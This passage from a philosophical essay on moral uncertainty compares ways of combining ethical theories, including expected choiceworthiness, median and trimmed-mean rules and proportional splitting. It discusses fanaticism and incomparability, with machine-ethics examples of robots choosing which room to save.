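They also suggest treating absolutist theories as rankings without numbers and using the Borda rule, under which a credence of 0.01 has little influence. Reasons structures support this suggestion, because an absolute prohibition on lying, like the one on killing, needs only an ordering of sets of properties. Infinite quantities appear only when we convert the weighing relation into numbers. Without numbers, however, we also lose any information about how much worse it is, on that theory, to lose ten lives than one.

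Another suggestion is to give lying the same importance on both theories and make saving lives infinitely less important on the absolutist one, where it would only break ties. MacAskill and colleagues find this less natural than giving saving lives the same importance on both, but they think Doug should have some credence in each way of matching the theories. With their numbers, he should lie if his credence in the version of utilitarianism matched to absolutism by the wrongness of lying is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

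Fanaticism can arise even when all the numbers are finite. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to attend to only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is an even chance that they are at home. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a theory with a very strong duty to save anyone in immediate danger.

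| Room | Utilitarianism (0.99) | Duty theory (0.01) | Expected value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −2 |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness sends the robot to the right, entirely because of the duty theory. Szabo and colleagues give the first formal definition of fanaticism and prove that this rule is as fanatical as a rule can be. They propose replacing it with either the credence-weighted median of each option's values, which they prove is not fanatical at all, or a trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the credence at the top and bottom before averaging. It avoids the most extreme form of fanaticism.

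The median goes too far in the other direction. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives an example with a credence of 0.51 in one theory and 0.49 in another. Option A is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and option B is worth 9 on both. The expected values are 0.2 for A and 9 for B, so B is the obvious hedge. But the medians are 10 and 9, so the median rule selects A despite a 0.49 chance that A is terrible. The rule also selects b over a in the example with P, Q and R, because a's median total is −1.

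A mean that trims 5% of the credence at each end gives sensible answers in both of these cases, sending the robot left and ranking B above A. But it would also discard a credence of 0.04 that an act is monstrous, even if avoiding the act required almost no sacrifice.

Lloyd prefers to divide a person's resources among the theories. In his main example, a donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours giving to global health and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations. If the stakes are equal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires her to give everything to global health, but Lloyd thinks she should split the money 60 to 40. Under a proportional split, a theory with a credence of 0.01 would determine how only 1% of the money is spent, however high its stakes. This is an attractive answer to fanaticism in charitable giving. Lloyd extends the approach to choices between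 separate options, but Doug must either lie or not, so he cannot divide his choice proportionally.

### Incomparable sets of properties

A theory with many unranked sets of properties can also have too much influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a theory on which one option is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This person can either save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache.

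We could assign numbers to the second theory's options in every way consistent with its ranking, and call one option more appropriate than another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness under every assignment. But one of these assignments gives the headache a value of a trillion and the hundred lives a value of 1. We then could not conclude that saving the lives is more appropriate, even though our credence in the second theory is tiny.

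MacAskill and colleagues think this approach works well enough for theories with only a few gaps, such as one that cannot rank an excellent career in music against an excellent career in philosophy. For theories with gaps nearly everywhere, they would rescale each set of numbers to have the same variance as utilitarianism. The largest differences in value on the two theories are then about equal, so the much higher credence in utilitarianism determines the choice.

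The problem does not arise when theories are combined by verdict. Under the never-outweighed rule, the second theory permits both options, while utilitarianism permits only saving the lives. Saving the lives is therefore certain to be permissible, and preventing the headache has only a 0.0001 chance of being permissible.

Rescaling can discard a comparison we have. Tarsney's example is someone divided between a theory on which only pleasure has value and one on which pleasure and beauty both have value but cannot be compared. The two theories seem to agree about pleasure, and combining them by property keeps that agreement and leaves only beauty unranked.

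### Two uses in machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral judgement into automated systems, have begun to add detail to the theories they combine. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) lets credences depend on the situation and even on the act being evaluated. In its example, a robot is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. The left-hand room contains scarce insulin that could save many people, and the right-hand room contains one patient. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory that values the left room at 1 and the right at 0, and a credence of 0.4 in a theory that values them at 4 and 3, so both theories favour the left.

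The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences reliably, so Szabo and Modgil reduce its credence in any evaluation that relies on prediction. Only the second theory's evaluation of the right-hand room avoids prediction, by applying a simple rule to save lives. The credences for the left-hand room remain 0.6 and 0.4, but those for the right-hand room become about 0.13 and 0.87. The expected values are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the left and about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 for the right. The robot therefore goes right, even though the left-hand room scores higher under both theories.

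Szabo and Modgil do not regard this as a defect and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a larger share of men than of women, although each department admitted women at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains how the reversal happens but does not justify it. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, the left would win whatever those credences were. Unreliable predictions are a form of uncertainty about facts, so it would be better to revise the estimated value of saving the insulin on each theory and leave the credences in the theories unchanged.

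The planning system in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a reasons structure. It defines a theory as a set of moral considerations, such as welfare or a ban on stealing, together with a rule for when an argument for one plan defeats an argument for another. An argument for a plan can be attacked if the plan turns out worse than an alternative by the theory's standard and this was foreseeable. The system selects the plan with the lowest expected number of successful attacks. Users rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences.

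In the test case, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. When Kolker and colleagues ranked Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and an absolute ban on stealing equally, the system still planned to steal, so the ban did not override the other theories. A higher-ranked theory overrides any lower one that disagrees with it by blocking that theory's attacks. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, the system chose a plan that put her at no risk and left him worse off. The definition allows a theory to have several considerations, but every theory in the paper has only one, so the tests did not cover how to weigh considerations within a theory.
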